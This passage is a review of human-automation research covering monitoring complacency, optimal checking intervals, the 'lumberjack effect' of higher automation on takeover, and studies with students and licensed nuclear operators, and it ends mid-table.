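Operators usually have other work to do while the automation runs. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation by having 40 participants each complete four 30-minute sessions on a simple PC flight simulator. Although the study comes from aviation, the participants' job was much like an operator's in a small control room.

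Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks between set levels, and watched four engine gauges. When a gauge went out of range, an automatic system normally reset it. If the system didn't, the participant had ten seconds to notice and reset the gauge by hand before the failure counted as a miss.

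The automation corrected a constant 87.5 per cent of malfunctions for some participants and a constant 56.25 per cent for others. For the rest, it switched between the two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed this to complacency, which means checking automation less often than its real risk of failure warrants.

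In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They detected failures very efficiently, and the automation's reliability made no difference. This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, but a gauge that stays wrong for ten seconds is much easier to catch than a pointer that jumps once. The experiment suggests that an operator with one clear display may monitor it well enough, and that missed failures are due more to divided attention than to boredom.

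Some people may be more prone to complacency than others. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire on their attitudes to automation and then did the same three kinds of task. Those who scored high for potential complacency were worse at monitoring the automation. They were also worse at the tracking task, which they did by hand, so the questionnaire may partly have picked out people who were less careful or less skilled in general.

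Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't eliminate it. It also concluded that people using imperfect decision aids overlook things the aid misses and act on its wrong advice, and that training and instructions don't prevent this.

### How often an operator ought to look

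In 2000, Neville Moray, a psychologist who had worked on trust in automation, and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way researchers identified complacency. They argued that even people who check at the best possible rate will miss some failures, so a missed failure is not evidence of complacency unless the best rate is known. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that the word is used to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the design may be at fault.

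Suppose a controller fails on average once in 1,000 hours, and the operator has to catch each failure within ten minutes. The operator must check the controller at least every ten minutes, or about 6,000 times for each failure. If the controller becomes ten times as reliable, the operator must still check it six times an hour, which is now about 60,000 checks for each failure. At five seconds a check, 120 controllers would take up the operator's whole hour, so an operator with 300 controllers can't check them all often enough, however conscientious they are.

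Many failures have no fixed deadline but do more damage the longer they go unnoticed, so there is a best interval between looks. Suppose each look costs *c*, failures occur at a rate of *λ* per minute, and an unnoticed failure loses *L* a minute. Looking every *T* minutes then costs *c*/*T* a minute. A failure goes unnoticed for *T*/2 minutes on average, so failures cost *λLT*/2 a minute. The total is lowest when the two costs are equal, at *T* = √(2*c*/(*λL*)).

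In the invented example below, each look takes five seconds of an operator's time, which costs about 8 cents at $60 an hour, and an unnoticed failure costs $100 a minute.

| | Controller fails once in 1,000 hours | Controller fails once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Best interval between looks | 10 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Average time a failure goes unnoticed | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Loss from each failure | $500 | $5,000 |
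| Cost of looks and failures per 1,000 hours | $1,000 | $100 |

The operator of the better controller is right to check it only a tenth as often. Failures become 100 times rarer, each one costs ten times as much, and the total cost falls by nine-tenths. Automation can therefore make failures rarer but worse even if operators lose no skill and behave sensibly.

To judge how often to check a controller, an operator has to know how reliable it is, and experience is a poor guide. Someone who has worked 2,000 hours a year for five years without seeing a failure can't tell whether the controller fails once in 10,000 hours or once in 100,000. If it fails once in 10,000 hours, an operator who assumes once in 100,000 will check it about a third as often as they should.

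In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson tried to work out the best rate for checking the gauges, which the 1993 experiment lacked. They had already repeated that experiment with 24 people, using a camera to track their eyes. The group with constantly reliable automation missed the most failures and looked at the gauges least. It did worse even than the group with constantly poor automation, so high reliability seems to have been more of a problem than constancy itself.

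To find how often people should look at each task, Bagheri and Jamieson had them look at one task at a time to the beat of a metronome, and measured how much they missed at different speeds. They then calculated the best way to divide one glance a second between the three tasks, which was to look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the aircraft every 1.5 seconds and the fuel tanks every 8.5 seconds. The best plan was almost the same for reliable and unreliable automation, because any failure lasted ten seconds and came without warning.

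But a look at the gauges was less likely to reveal a failure when the automation was reliable. Someone following the plan would look about 140 times in ten minutes. The poor automation had seven failures to find, or one for every 20 looks, and the reliable automation had two, or one for every 70. Bagheri and Jamieson suggested that finding a failure encourages people to keep looking, so the experiment may have discouraged the group with better automation.

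At first, this group moved further from the best plan for dividing their attention. They improved after the first half hour, and by about 80 minutes they were monitoring much as the other groups did. Bagheri and Jamieson argued that this counts against complacency, which should grow as people get used to reliable automation. The trend does support their argument, but for much of the experiment the group looked too seldom, which Moray himself would call complacent. Their detection also stayed lower after their monitoring improved, so they may sometimes have looked at a gauge without noticing that it was wrong.

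The calculation assumed that people look at regular intervals, though Bagheri and Jamieson acknowledged that someone watching a fuel tank would probably look more often as the level neared its limit. Researchers at Delft University of Technology later tracked people's eyes as they watched six dials, and found that the chance of looking at a dial depended on its pointer's position and speed. This is a sensible way to watch a plant whose sensors work, but a bad way to find a level sensor stuck at 60 per cent, because the reading stays in the middle of the scale and never moves.

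### When people take over from automation they distrust

People in the gauge experiments could not choose whether to use the automation. In the 1990s, Moray and his colleagues ran experiments on a simulated pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid such as milk to kill germs. Participants could run the plant automatically or take manual control, and it sometimes developed faults.

Lee and Moray asked participants how much they trusted the automatic controllers and modelled how the ratings changed over time. In a model of this kind, trust can depend on its own recent level as well as on what the plant has just done, so a single fault can continue to lower trust after the plant has recovered. People's responses to the faults also depended on their confidence in their own ability to run the plant by hand. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* continued this work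 with four experiments in which participants rated both their trust and their self-confidence.

If the choice depends on both trust and self-confidence, a fault need not make an operator take over, because someone who trusts the automation less than before may still trust it more than their own skills. This may be linked to the loss of practice that worried Bainbridge, since operators who rarely control the plant by hand may lose the confidence to do so and leave the automation running when it is plainly going wrong. An overconfident operator can also switch off a controller that was doing the job better.

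In another pasteurisation experiment, Muir and Moray found that participants used the automation when they trusted it and preferred to work by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. By the earlier arithmetic, monitoring a reliable controller less is correct. It becomes dangerous when the trust is misplaced, and trust ratings can't show whether the controller deserves the trust.

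How trust first forms is less certain. Muir and Moray concluded that it begins as faith, then comes to be based on the machine's dependability and finally on its predictability. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues followed the same procedure with undergraduates but did not find that faith was the best predictor of overall trust.

People may also be slower to abandon faulty automation than these results suggest. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which participants sorted characters into letters and numbers while correcting the position of a drifting marker. They could hand the sorting to an automatic system. Only 35 per cent did so in normal conditions and 50 per cent when they were busy, but the proportion did not fall after the system failed. When Riley tested pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing. Sorting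 characters is much simpler than running a pasteurisation plant, where a faulty controller quickly affects everything else the operator is doing.

### Automation that shows people where to look

More recently, researchers have tested whether one kind of automation can help people notice when another fails. In 2025, researchers at the University of Western Australia reported an experiment with 192 participants in simulated air traffic control, where the job is to keep aircraft a safe distance apart. Both kinds of automation have close industrial equivalents.

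One system highlighted aircraft in conflict and left the participant to separate them. The other, with a higher degree of automation, separated the aircraft itself. Some participants had one system and some had both, and the automation failed once for each person.

When the system that separated the aircraft failed, participants with working highlights detected the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than those without highlights and missed it 8 percentage points less often. But when the highlights failed at the same time, participants missed the failure 15 percentage points more often than those who had never had highlights.

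People who had only the highlights did worst. When the highlights failed, they missed the conflict 42 percentage points more often than people with only the more advanced system missed its failure. This goes against a simple reading of the lumberjack effect, since the people doing more of the work by hand were less likely to notice the failure. They apparently relied on the highlights to tell them where to look and stopped searching the rest of the screen.

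AI visual inspection often works in a similar way, with software drawing a box around a suspected defect and a person deciding what to do about it. If inspectors respond as the air traffic participants did, they will judge the boxes well but often miss defects outside them. To discover this, a factory would have to include known defects that the software had missed and count how many the inspectors found, as well as measuring how well they judge the boxes.

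### Students, short sessions and frequent failures

Even the most reliable automation in the gauge experiment failed twice in ten minutes, or twelve times an hour. A controller that fails once in 1,000 hours is 12,000 times as reliable. At that rate, researchers would need about 500 two-hour sessions to show one participant a single failure. The Western Australian design is closer to plant conditions because each participant faced only one failure, but it needs many people, and they still expect something to happen during the session. In the gauge experiment, the researchers even told participants that the automation would sometimes fail.

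These conditions probably make students more watchful than operators who have seen nothing go wrong for years. Two hours is also too short to build the trust that comes from a decade with the same controller, or to forget how to manage without it. The experiments may therefore understate the problem.

In other respects they may exaggerate it. The students had just learned the task and did not know which readings usually matter. They worked alone, with no alarm to tell them that the automation had failed, and lost nothing if the simulated fuel tank ran dry. Experienced operators know their plant, and control-room crews can share the watching. But Parasuraman and Manzey found that experts become complacent too, so some of these advantages may be smaller than they seem.

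## Laboratory experiments on taking over when automation fails

After noticing a failure, an operator has the harder job of diagnosing it and bringing the process back under control. Bainbridge expected people who had only been watching to do this badly. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this idea by having some people control a simulated system and others watch a machine control it, then introducing a failure.

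### Controlling compared with watching

Kessel and Wickens (1982), in *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, tested 18 people on a simple task in which a cursor had to follow a target wandering across a screen. Some participants steered the cursor with a hand control, and others watched an autopilot steer it. Occasionally the cursor abruptly began to respond differently to the control, which made it much harder to keep on target. Participants pulled a trigger when they noticed the change. If they did not do so within six seconds, the cursor went back to normal.

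The people who were steering detected the changes faster and more accurately. Somebody who has just pushed the control knows what the cursor should do next, and can push it slightly again to check whether something has changed. A watcher sees only where the cursor goes after the autopilot has corrected part of the error. Kessel and Wickens suspected that people also felt the change through their hands, but removing the joystick's resistance did not make detection worse.

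*The Internal Model*, an earlier conference paper by Kessel and Wickens, describes what happened when people switched between steering and watching after three days. Those who had steered first and then watched were better at detecting failures than people who had watched from the start. Another group watched for all six days and gained nothing from the first three. People who went from watching to steering had a small advantage on their first day of steering, but it was gone by the second.

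Practice at controlling therefore made people better at monitoring, but practice at monitoring did little to improve either skill. This supports Bainbridge's concern about operators who have never run a plant by hand. However, each group had only six people, and they switched roles immediately, so the experiment can't show whether the benefit of manual practice would last through ten years in a control room.

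An experiment with pilots found the opposite. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1977 study by Ephrath and Curry in which 15 professional pilots landed a simulated aircraft with no visibility. The pilots took longer to detect a failure in the direction they were steering by hand than in one the autopilot controlled, and they missed failures only in the direction they were steering.

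The engineer William Rouse suggested an explanation for the conflict: controlling a system helps people detect a failure if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention to notice those clues. Following a cursor is easy, whereas landing blind takes a pilot's full attention. Kessel and Wickens's data fit this explanation, because a second task reduced detection more among people who were steering than among those who were watching. An operator struggling to control a difficult process by hand might also mistake the first signs of a fault for the effects of clumsy control.

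Neither experiment looked at what people did after detecting the failure. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris had people make planning decisions with an expert system, a program that recommends what to do, and then took the program away. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that the participants then took longer to decide. The slowdown was greatest in the group whose program had chosen an action and carried it out once the person agreed.

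Endsley and Kiris attributed such problems to being out of the loop. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) separates this into three failures. People don't notice that something is wrong, don't understand what it is, or have lost the skill to deal with it. Wickens links poor understanding to the generation effect, the finding that people remember what they produced themselves better than what they only saw. An operator remembers opening a valve an hour ago, but may never have known that the software opened another.

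### Taking the aid away

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, psychologists in Berlin, studied how people take over in a task much closer to plant work. They trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft, in which control loops held oxygen, pressure and three other quantities at their targets. When a valve stuck or a sensor failed, an alarm came on. The student had to identify the fault and order the right repair, then control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took.

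One group of 14 did all this without help. The other three groups each had a different aid, and all three aids gave the same diagnosis.

| What the aid did | Average time to order the right repair | Average time oxygen was out of range | People who followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 143 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions to take | 28.5 seconds | 138 seconds | 7 of 14 |
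| Also carried them out, once the student agreed | 20.9 seconds | 103 seconds | 5 of 14 |

The experiment ran for five blocks of 40 minutes. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the three between. While the aids were working, nearly every diagnosis was right, compared with 91 per cent in the group without one. The most automated aid gave the best results. Its diagnoses were no better than the other aids', but its users reached a diagnosis faster and spent less time checking the ones it gave.

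After the aids were removed, all three groups diagnosed faults faster than before they had used them, and just as accurately. The only sign of harm was in how long oxygen stayed out of range. On this measure, the students who had continued to operate the valves themselves had improved considerably since the first block, while those whose aid had operated the valves for them had become slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call these indications weak.

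Most of that difference came from practice the third group had missed, since the group's performance had barely declined. The group is a reasonable model of an operator who starts work in an automated plant and never learns to run it by hand, but a poorer model of an experienced operator whose skills fade, which would take much longer than two hours. The students also didn't have to notice that the aid had gone, so the final block tested their skill but not their attention.

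The experiment tested attention separately. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis near the end of the fourth block, after diagnosing 18 faults in a row correctly. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the instructors had warned them to check. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. The most automated aid misled the fewest students, but the differences between degrees of automation were not significant.

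Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the readings needed to detect the error. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, but those who missed it spent as little time on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues describe this as looking without seeing. A supervisor who checked only that operators had opened the right screens would not have noticed a problem with these 11.

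Even so, the aids prevented more errors than they caused. Over the 19 faults in the three middle blocks, students with an aid made about 0.4 wrong diagnoses on average, and those working by hand made about 1.7. If people kept accepting wrong diagnoses at the same rate, an aid would have to be wrong about one time in five before they did better without it. However, in nearly all the remaining errors, the person and the software are both wrong, so neither can correct the other.

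Two other experiments give conflicting evidence on how much the software should do. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues used an earlier version of the same simulation to compare an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. After a complete failure of the aid, people who had used the more automated version took over better, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. But the veto period gave them a fixed time with little else to do, so the difference may have come from the time available for checking.

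Kerstholt and Passenier gave 30 maritime students one of two aids for diagnosing faults in a simulated ship. One aid required them to enter readings before it gave advice, and the other did everything itself. Gawron reports that both aids gave the same advice, but students with the fully automatic aid took more wrong actions. After the researchers removed both aids, the students who had been entering readings solved problems more systematically. Entering the readings may have taught them which ones mattered.

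### The lumberjack effect

Wickens summarises the lumberjack effect as "the higher the tree, the harder it falls", where the tree's height is the degree of automation. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Manzey, which statistically combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation.

The researchers could not average the results directly because the experiments had measured different things. One might record seconds to find a fault and another the percentage of correct decisions, and few reported the size of their effects in a comparable form. The researchers therefore ranked the conditions within each experiment, first from least to most automated and then from worst to best performance. If the difference between two conditions was not statistically significant, they gave both the same rank.

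They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, by comparing every pair of conditions to see whether the more automated one did better or worse. A tau of +1 means more automation was better in every pair, −1 means it was worse in every pair, and 0 means there was no consistent direction.

The time that oxygen was out of range in the Berlin experiment is an example of this calculation. The three aids form three pairs. The two less automated aids tied, and the most automated aid did worse than each of them, so the score is −2 out of a possible 3. The usual correction for ties divides by √(3 × 2) instead of 3, which gives a tau of −0.82, the same value as in the meta-analysis.

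The researchers averaged tau across the experiments, counting each one equally.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | More automation was better | No difference | More automation was worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Takeover after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

More automation clearly went with better routine performance. The nine values for takeover are much less consistent: −1, −0.84, −0.82, −0.41, −0.33, 0, 0, 0.03 and 0.33. The researchers tested only for an effect in the direction they expected, and found that an average this far below zero would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Allowing for an effect in either direction would double that to about 6 per cent, just above the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance.

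Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Manzey and colleagues called their takeover effect weak, but its tau was −0.82, one of the largest values in the set, because weak and strong effects get the same ranks once they are significant. In an experiment with two conditions, tau can only be −1, 0 or +1. A small experiment may also fail to detect a real difference, which is then ranked as a tie. The average of −0.34 is therefore evidence about the direction of the effect, but a plant's owner can't use it to estimate how much longer a takeover will take.

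The researchers suspected that automation begins to harm takeover performance when it goes from describing the situation to choosing what to do. In six experiments from their meta-analysis that had compared automation on either side of that boundary, they found a correlation of −0.90 between degree of automation and takeover performance. They concluded that if takeover is a serious concern, people should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

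According to the table of individual results, however, only two of the six experiments appear to have measured takeover. Their values were −0.82 and −1, an average of −0.91. Both came from the Berlin laboratory and used the same life-support simulation. The second tested 32 students with two aids, once by day and once after they had been awake for more than 20 hours. At night, users of the more automated aid had much more trouble taking over. The average for the other seven experiments is −0.17.

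Other kinds of evidence also support a boundary at the point where automation starts to choose the action. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots dealt with ice on a simulated aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Wrong information made pilots perform worse with both aids, but more so with the one that recommended a response. Rovira and colleagues found a similar result in a study of military command decisions. These experiments measured whether people followed bad advice, and the degree of automation had no effect on that measure in the Berlin experiment.

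An experiment with a simulated space robotic arm, described by Wickens, adds some support. One group moved the arm by hand, one steered it along a line on the screen, and one had an autopilot that followed the line. After six successful trials, the system received wrong coordinates on the seventh, so the line led into a table, and the proximity warning also failed. The autopilot group did best in the first six trials and worst in the seventh. The group with only the line gained some of the benefit when the line was right and lost little when it was wrong.

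It is less clear that lost situation awareness explains the effect. Wickens describes the correlation between awareness and the degree of automation as weak but significant, and adds that it doesn't establish a cause. The meta-analysis also measured awareness in a partly circular way. Some experiments froze the simulation and asked people questions about it, but for others the researchers counted errors such as following wrong advice as signs of poor awareness. Poor awareness can't explain those errors, because it is partly defined by them.

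Wickens also describes a more direct test, in which 48 people with air traffic control experience worked in a simulator. An aid recommended how to keep aircraft apart, and eventually gave advice that would have steered one aircraft too close to another. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's heights. Those who had it answered more questions about the traffic correctly and coped much better with the aid's first failure. This is good evidence that information helps, but the display also showed the conflict the aid had missed, so it may have helped more by revealing that error than by keeping participants in the loop beforehand.

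Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students, one used Air Force staff who were new to the task, and three used experts. The researchers found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule that out, and later studies of licensed nuclear operators have challenged the effect.

### Running a small chemical process

Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, tested the effect on a simulated chemical process at Idaho National Laboratory. The process heated water, stored it and mixed it with a chemical in two tanks, each supplying a customer who wanted a particular concentration and flow. Seven quantities had to stay within limits. If one went too far outside them, the simulation shut down and restarted.

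In an earlier version of the experiment, 101 psychology students spent about an hour each on the process, and many lost control of it and never regained it. In the second version, 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators, spent ten hours each. They all had to run the process by hand for ten minutes without a shutdown before they could begin.

Each participant worked with four arrangements. In the manual arrangement, they adjusted every pump and valve. In the intermediate one, software warned of trouble and proposed a remedy, which it carried out if the participant agreed. In the adaptable one, participants chose which sections of the process to hand over to the software. In the automatic one, software ran everything, but participants could override it. In each 20-minute run, a customer's requirements changed twice and two faults occurred. In each fault, either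 the automation stopped controlling a pump properly or a pump began to lose flow without warning. The table gives the average number of seconds per minute for which some part of the process was out of range.

| Arrangement | Minute before a customer's change | Minute during it | Minute after it | Minute after a pump fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.9 | 10.6 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Intermediate | 1.8 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
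| Adaptable | 0.8 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| Automatic | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 16.7 |

The lumberjack effect predicts this pattern. Automation did better than manual control while the equipment worked, but after a fault the process spent nearly three times as long out of range under full automation. The researchers had hoped that letting people choose what to automate would avoid this trade-off, but it did not. The manual operators were already adjusting the pumps when one began to fail, so they had to do more of the same. The others had to notice the fault, find the pump and switch it to manual before they could adjust it.

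Faults were as common as customers' changes, which is very unfavourable to automation. Even so, the total time out of range over the four minutes in the table was 30.3 seconds under manual control and 22.2 with full automation. Full automation saved 19 seconds per change and added about 11 per fault, so by this measure manual control would do better only if there were at least 1.7 faults for every change.

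Shutdowns are a better measure of severity, and by that measure automation has less of an advantage. After a pump fault, shutdowns occurred in about one in 17 cases under manual control and one in eight with full automation. In the minutes around customers' changes, there were nine shutdowns under manual control and one with full automation. Over the whole experiment, each had roughly 17 shutdowns. Automation would have fewer than manual control if faults were rarer, or if there were much longer stretches of ordinary running, as in a real plant.

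The experiment gives little support to the idea that awareness was the cause. When asked what had happened in the last three minutes, participants averaged 5.81 out of 6 under manual control and 5.73 with full automation. When asked which quantities were out of range at that moment, they scored lowest under manual control, perhaps because more was going wrong.

Practice made a larger difference. Averaged over all four arrangements, the time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth. Wickens considers the first failure the worst because it is a complete surprise. This design largely removed the surprise, because people saw 32 faults in four days and had good reason to expect more.

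### Computerised procedures and steam generators

Nuclear plants provide written procedures for emergencies, and software can now do part of the work of following them. In *Effects of Automation for Emergency Operating Procedures on Human Performance* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2021), 20 students of nuclear engineering and related subjects dealt with a simulated burst tube in a steam generator. Such a burst lets water from the reactor leak into the steam system, and the water may then escape from the plant. The students used the procedures on paper, as images on a screen with links between them, and in a computerised form that also brought up the readings and controls needed for each step.

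The students performed best with the computerised form, which they also found the least demanding, and worst on paper. But when the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions, students using the computerised form knew less about the state of the plant and were less able to predict what would happen next. The students understood the readings equally well with all three forms. Qing and colleagues think that students using the computerised form concentrated on one screen and paid less attention to the other three. The procedures never failed, so the students' reduced awareness did no harm, and the experiment shows only that one of the conditions for a poor takeover was present.

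Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, compared degrees of automation in controlling a simulated steam generator. Two high degrees on their scale, consensual operation and high automation, gave the best overall results. This agrees with the part of the lumberjack effect that concerns routine performance. In Berlin, an aid that acted only with the user's consent also gave the best routine results, but its users were the worst at controlling the system once the aid was gone. A designer who compared only routine results would not discover this.

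### When controllers fail and software gives advice

In most of these experiments, one piece of automation fails and the person is left without it. A modern control room may have a second system that can advise the operator. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, studied this at the Polytechnic University of Turin with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. After an hour's training, each spent an hour running a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 different alarms.

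The plant's automation failed in three ways, each harder to deal with than the last. First, the pressure controller for the methanol tank stopped working, and the participant had to operate the nitrogen valve by hand. Next, the nitrogen valve itself failed, and the participant had to discover this and switch to a backup. Finally, a temperature controller and the manual control for the cooling water both failed, and the participant had to watch for overheating in the reactor and call a supervisor.

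The researchers divided the participants into four groups. The first had paper procedures and unranked alarms. The second had paper procedures and alarms ranked by importance. The third had ranked alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same as the third, plus an AI system that suggested what to do.

Ranking the alarms clearly helped. People without the ranking took longer to react, opened more screens than they needed, and sometimes followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm mattered. Reactions to the AI advice were more mixed. Many people preferred the procedures on the screen, and some turned to the AI only when they saw they had no time to work through a procedure. Others didn't notice its suggestions at first, or skipped steps in them. People who tried to follow both the procedures and the AI sometimes thought the two conflicted, and then stopped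 using the AI.

People in the aid experiments relied on software too much, whereas many in Turin relied on it too little. The Berlin students had used an aid for hours, and it had always been right. The Turin participants first encountered theirs during an emergency, when they also had a familiar alternative. An operator whose software gives advice only in rare emergencies would be more like the Turin participants, and might ignore good advice when it is most useful.

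Amazu and colleagues reported these observations separately from the comparison of the groups' scores, so they are better evidence of how people used the advice than of how much it helped. The participants were also new to the plant, and some of their difficulties had nothing to do with automation. One person trying to close a window pressed the emergency shutdown button because both buttons were blue. In the third scenario, the supervisor told everyone to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but nobody managed to ignore the other alarms.

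The researchers recommend that control rooms let operators use their own judgement first and show AI suggestions only when asked. This would give operators some of the practice that the most automated aid in Berlin took away. But it would also delay the advice, and the people in Turin who chose to use it were often short of time already. A plant could compare the two arrangements by timing operators in a simulator, with faults that leave them two minutes to act and faults that leave them twenty.

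## Professional operators in control rooms and full-scale simulators

Most people in the laboratory experiments were students who had learned their task a few hours earlier, whereas power station operators have years of training and work in crews on a plant they know well. Since about 2018, researchers have argued over whether the laboratory findings apply to these operators. Nearly all the evidence comes from nuclear power, because the industry has full-scale simulators and licensed crews to run them.

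### Monitoring a running plant

In the 1990s, Mumaw, Roth, Vicente and Burns studied what nuclear operators do on ordinary days. For *Operator monitoring during normal operations* (1997), they observed and interviewed 27 operators at two plants, for more than 200 hours in all. Both plants were in Canada, according to Roth's *Finishing the Interface Design*. One had an older control room with almost nothing but wired gauges and switches, and the other was newer and slightly more computerised.

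*There is more to monitoring a nuclear power plant than meets the eye* (2000) concluded that the hard part of monitoring a plant in normal operation was deciding which of many changes were worth pursuing. Many people had assumed the work was like Mackworth's clock test, a long wait for a faint signal against a still background, but in these control rooms the background was seldom still. Suppose that on a site with twenty tanks, six alarms are on because of maintenance and a dozen levels are changing. A seventh alarm is easy to see, but the operator has to judge whether it indicates a problem.

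The operators had also found ways to make the job easier, which Roth calls "finishing the design". They made important information stand out, removed changes that meant nothing, and produced information that the designers had not provided. On the tank site, an operator might temporarily set the alarm on tank four to sound at 50 per cent, as a reminder to start the second pump.

Participants in laboratory monitoring studies can't alter the display, and they usually have no knowledge that would give them a reason to check one gauge over another. The operators used their knowledge of the plant to decide where to look, which is why Roth describes monitoring as problem solving rather than keeping watch.

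These observations are good evidence that the clock test is a poor model of the job, but much weaker evidence that professionals catch the failures students miss, because the researchers watched normal operation and did not count what the operators overlooked.

A follow-up study, *More About Operator Monitoring under Normal Operations*, covered eleven operators for about 88 hours in a modern plant with more automation and more computer displays. The operators chose ways of working that kept their workload within their limits. They also needed to know more about the displays than operators in the older control rooms did, though not more about the plant. A wall of gauges shows the same readings all the time, and operators have to add whatever else they need. Computer screens can show readings in many ways, and operators have to choose what suits the moment. Learning to do that takes time away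 from learning how the plant behaves, which is the knowledge Bainbridge worried about.

In *Field study confirms the belief that keeping busy helps control room operators*, Jensen asked nuclear operators to rate their alertness and workload every 20 minutes over nine eight-hour shifts, which produced 560 pairs of ratings. Low alertness appeared only in the early morning, and Jensen concluded that having work to do helped operators stay alert at night. Laboratory findings about bored watchers may therefore apply to control room operators much better at four in the morning than at ten.

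### Experiments with automated procedures

The main experiments with professional crews took place at Halden in Norway, where an international research project has a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) reanalysed three studies from Halden and one from France. Two of the four compared degrees of automation in computerised procedures.

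In the French experiment, at the electricity company EDF, participants did routine work more efficiently when the software did more of the procedure. The degree of automation made no difference to how they handled failures, their situation awareness or their workload. This offers little reassurance, because the test statistics fit a design with only six participants. Most were engineers without an operator's licence, and they worked alone. They were also free to ignore the procedure system, so they may never have depended on it enough to have trouble without it.

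The Norwegian experiment was more realistic. Eight licensed crews worked with procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. Skraaning and Jamieson later described the scenario. Each crew spent about half an hour on a routine test that opened and closed 16 pilot valves, which operate the plant's pressure relief valves. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to shut the opening with a block valve.

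The researchers then caused a disturbance that activated the pressure relief system, such as a leak in the turbine hall or the loss of a cooling pump. If the crew was slow to close the block valve, the reactor would lose coolant and its temperature would fall quickly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, the relief system opened again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more. The scenario had four versions, with different valves and disturbances, so that each crew could work once at each degree of automation.

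More automation did not make the crews slower or worse at dealing with the stuck valve, or change their workload. The crews scored better on the researchers' measure of situation awareness as automation increased, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. But the operators' own ratings matched the prediction. With more automation, they reported poorer cooperation with it and more of the difficulties of being out of the loop.

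In another Halden study, from 2009, researchers looked directly for operators who had lost track of the plant. Automation took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50 per cent of reactor power, and the crews stepped in when something failed. The researchers used the crews' scores, video recordings, interviews and the judgement of a process expert, who pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to be out of the loop. They found 17 probable episodes, against 127 cases in which the crew appeared to be in the loop. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent.

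This counts against the idea that crews in highly automated plants usually lose track of what is happening, but it can't show whether automation makes things worse. The study varied staffing, scenario difficulty and how much the displays showed, but had no crews running the plant by hand for comparison. The operators had also never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, and people probably watch a new machine more closely than one they have had for ten years.

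The oldest of the four studies, from 1998, shows a problem with the idea of a degree of automation. Three experts had classified six realistic scenarios as more or less automated. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification using records of how many controllers, protections and automatic sequences had operated, for how long, and how often operators had taken over from them manually. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula.

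A procedure system with four versions avoids this problem because the task stays the same and only the software changes. The problem is greater when ranking whole plants. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning recall a 2014 workshop of petroleum engineers on automated drilling. A speaker whose technical group had spent five or six meetings on scales of automation asked whether anyone there found the scales useful, and nobody did.

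### How much evidence there is from professionals

The same article compares the Norwegian experiment with the four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that did not use students. The table below adds the French experiment from the 2018 reanalysis and shows the effect of more automation in each experiment.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Takeover | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
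| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | Better | No entry | No entry |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | No difference | No difference | No difference |
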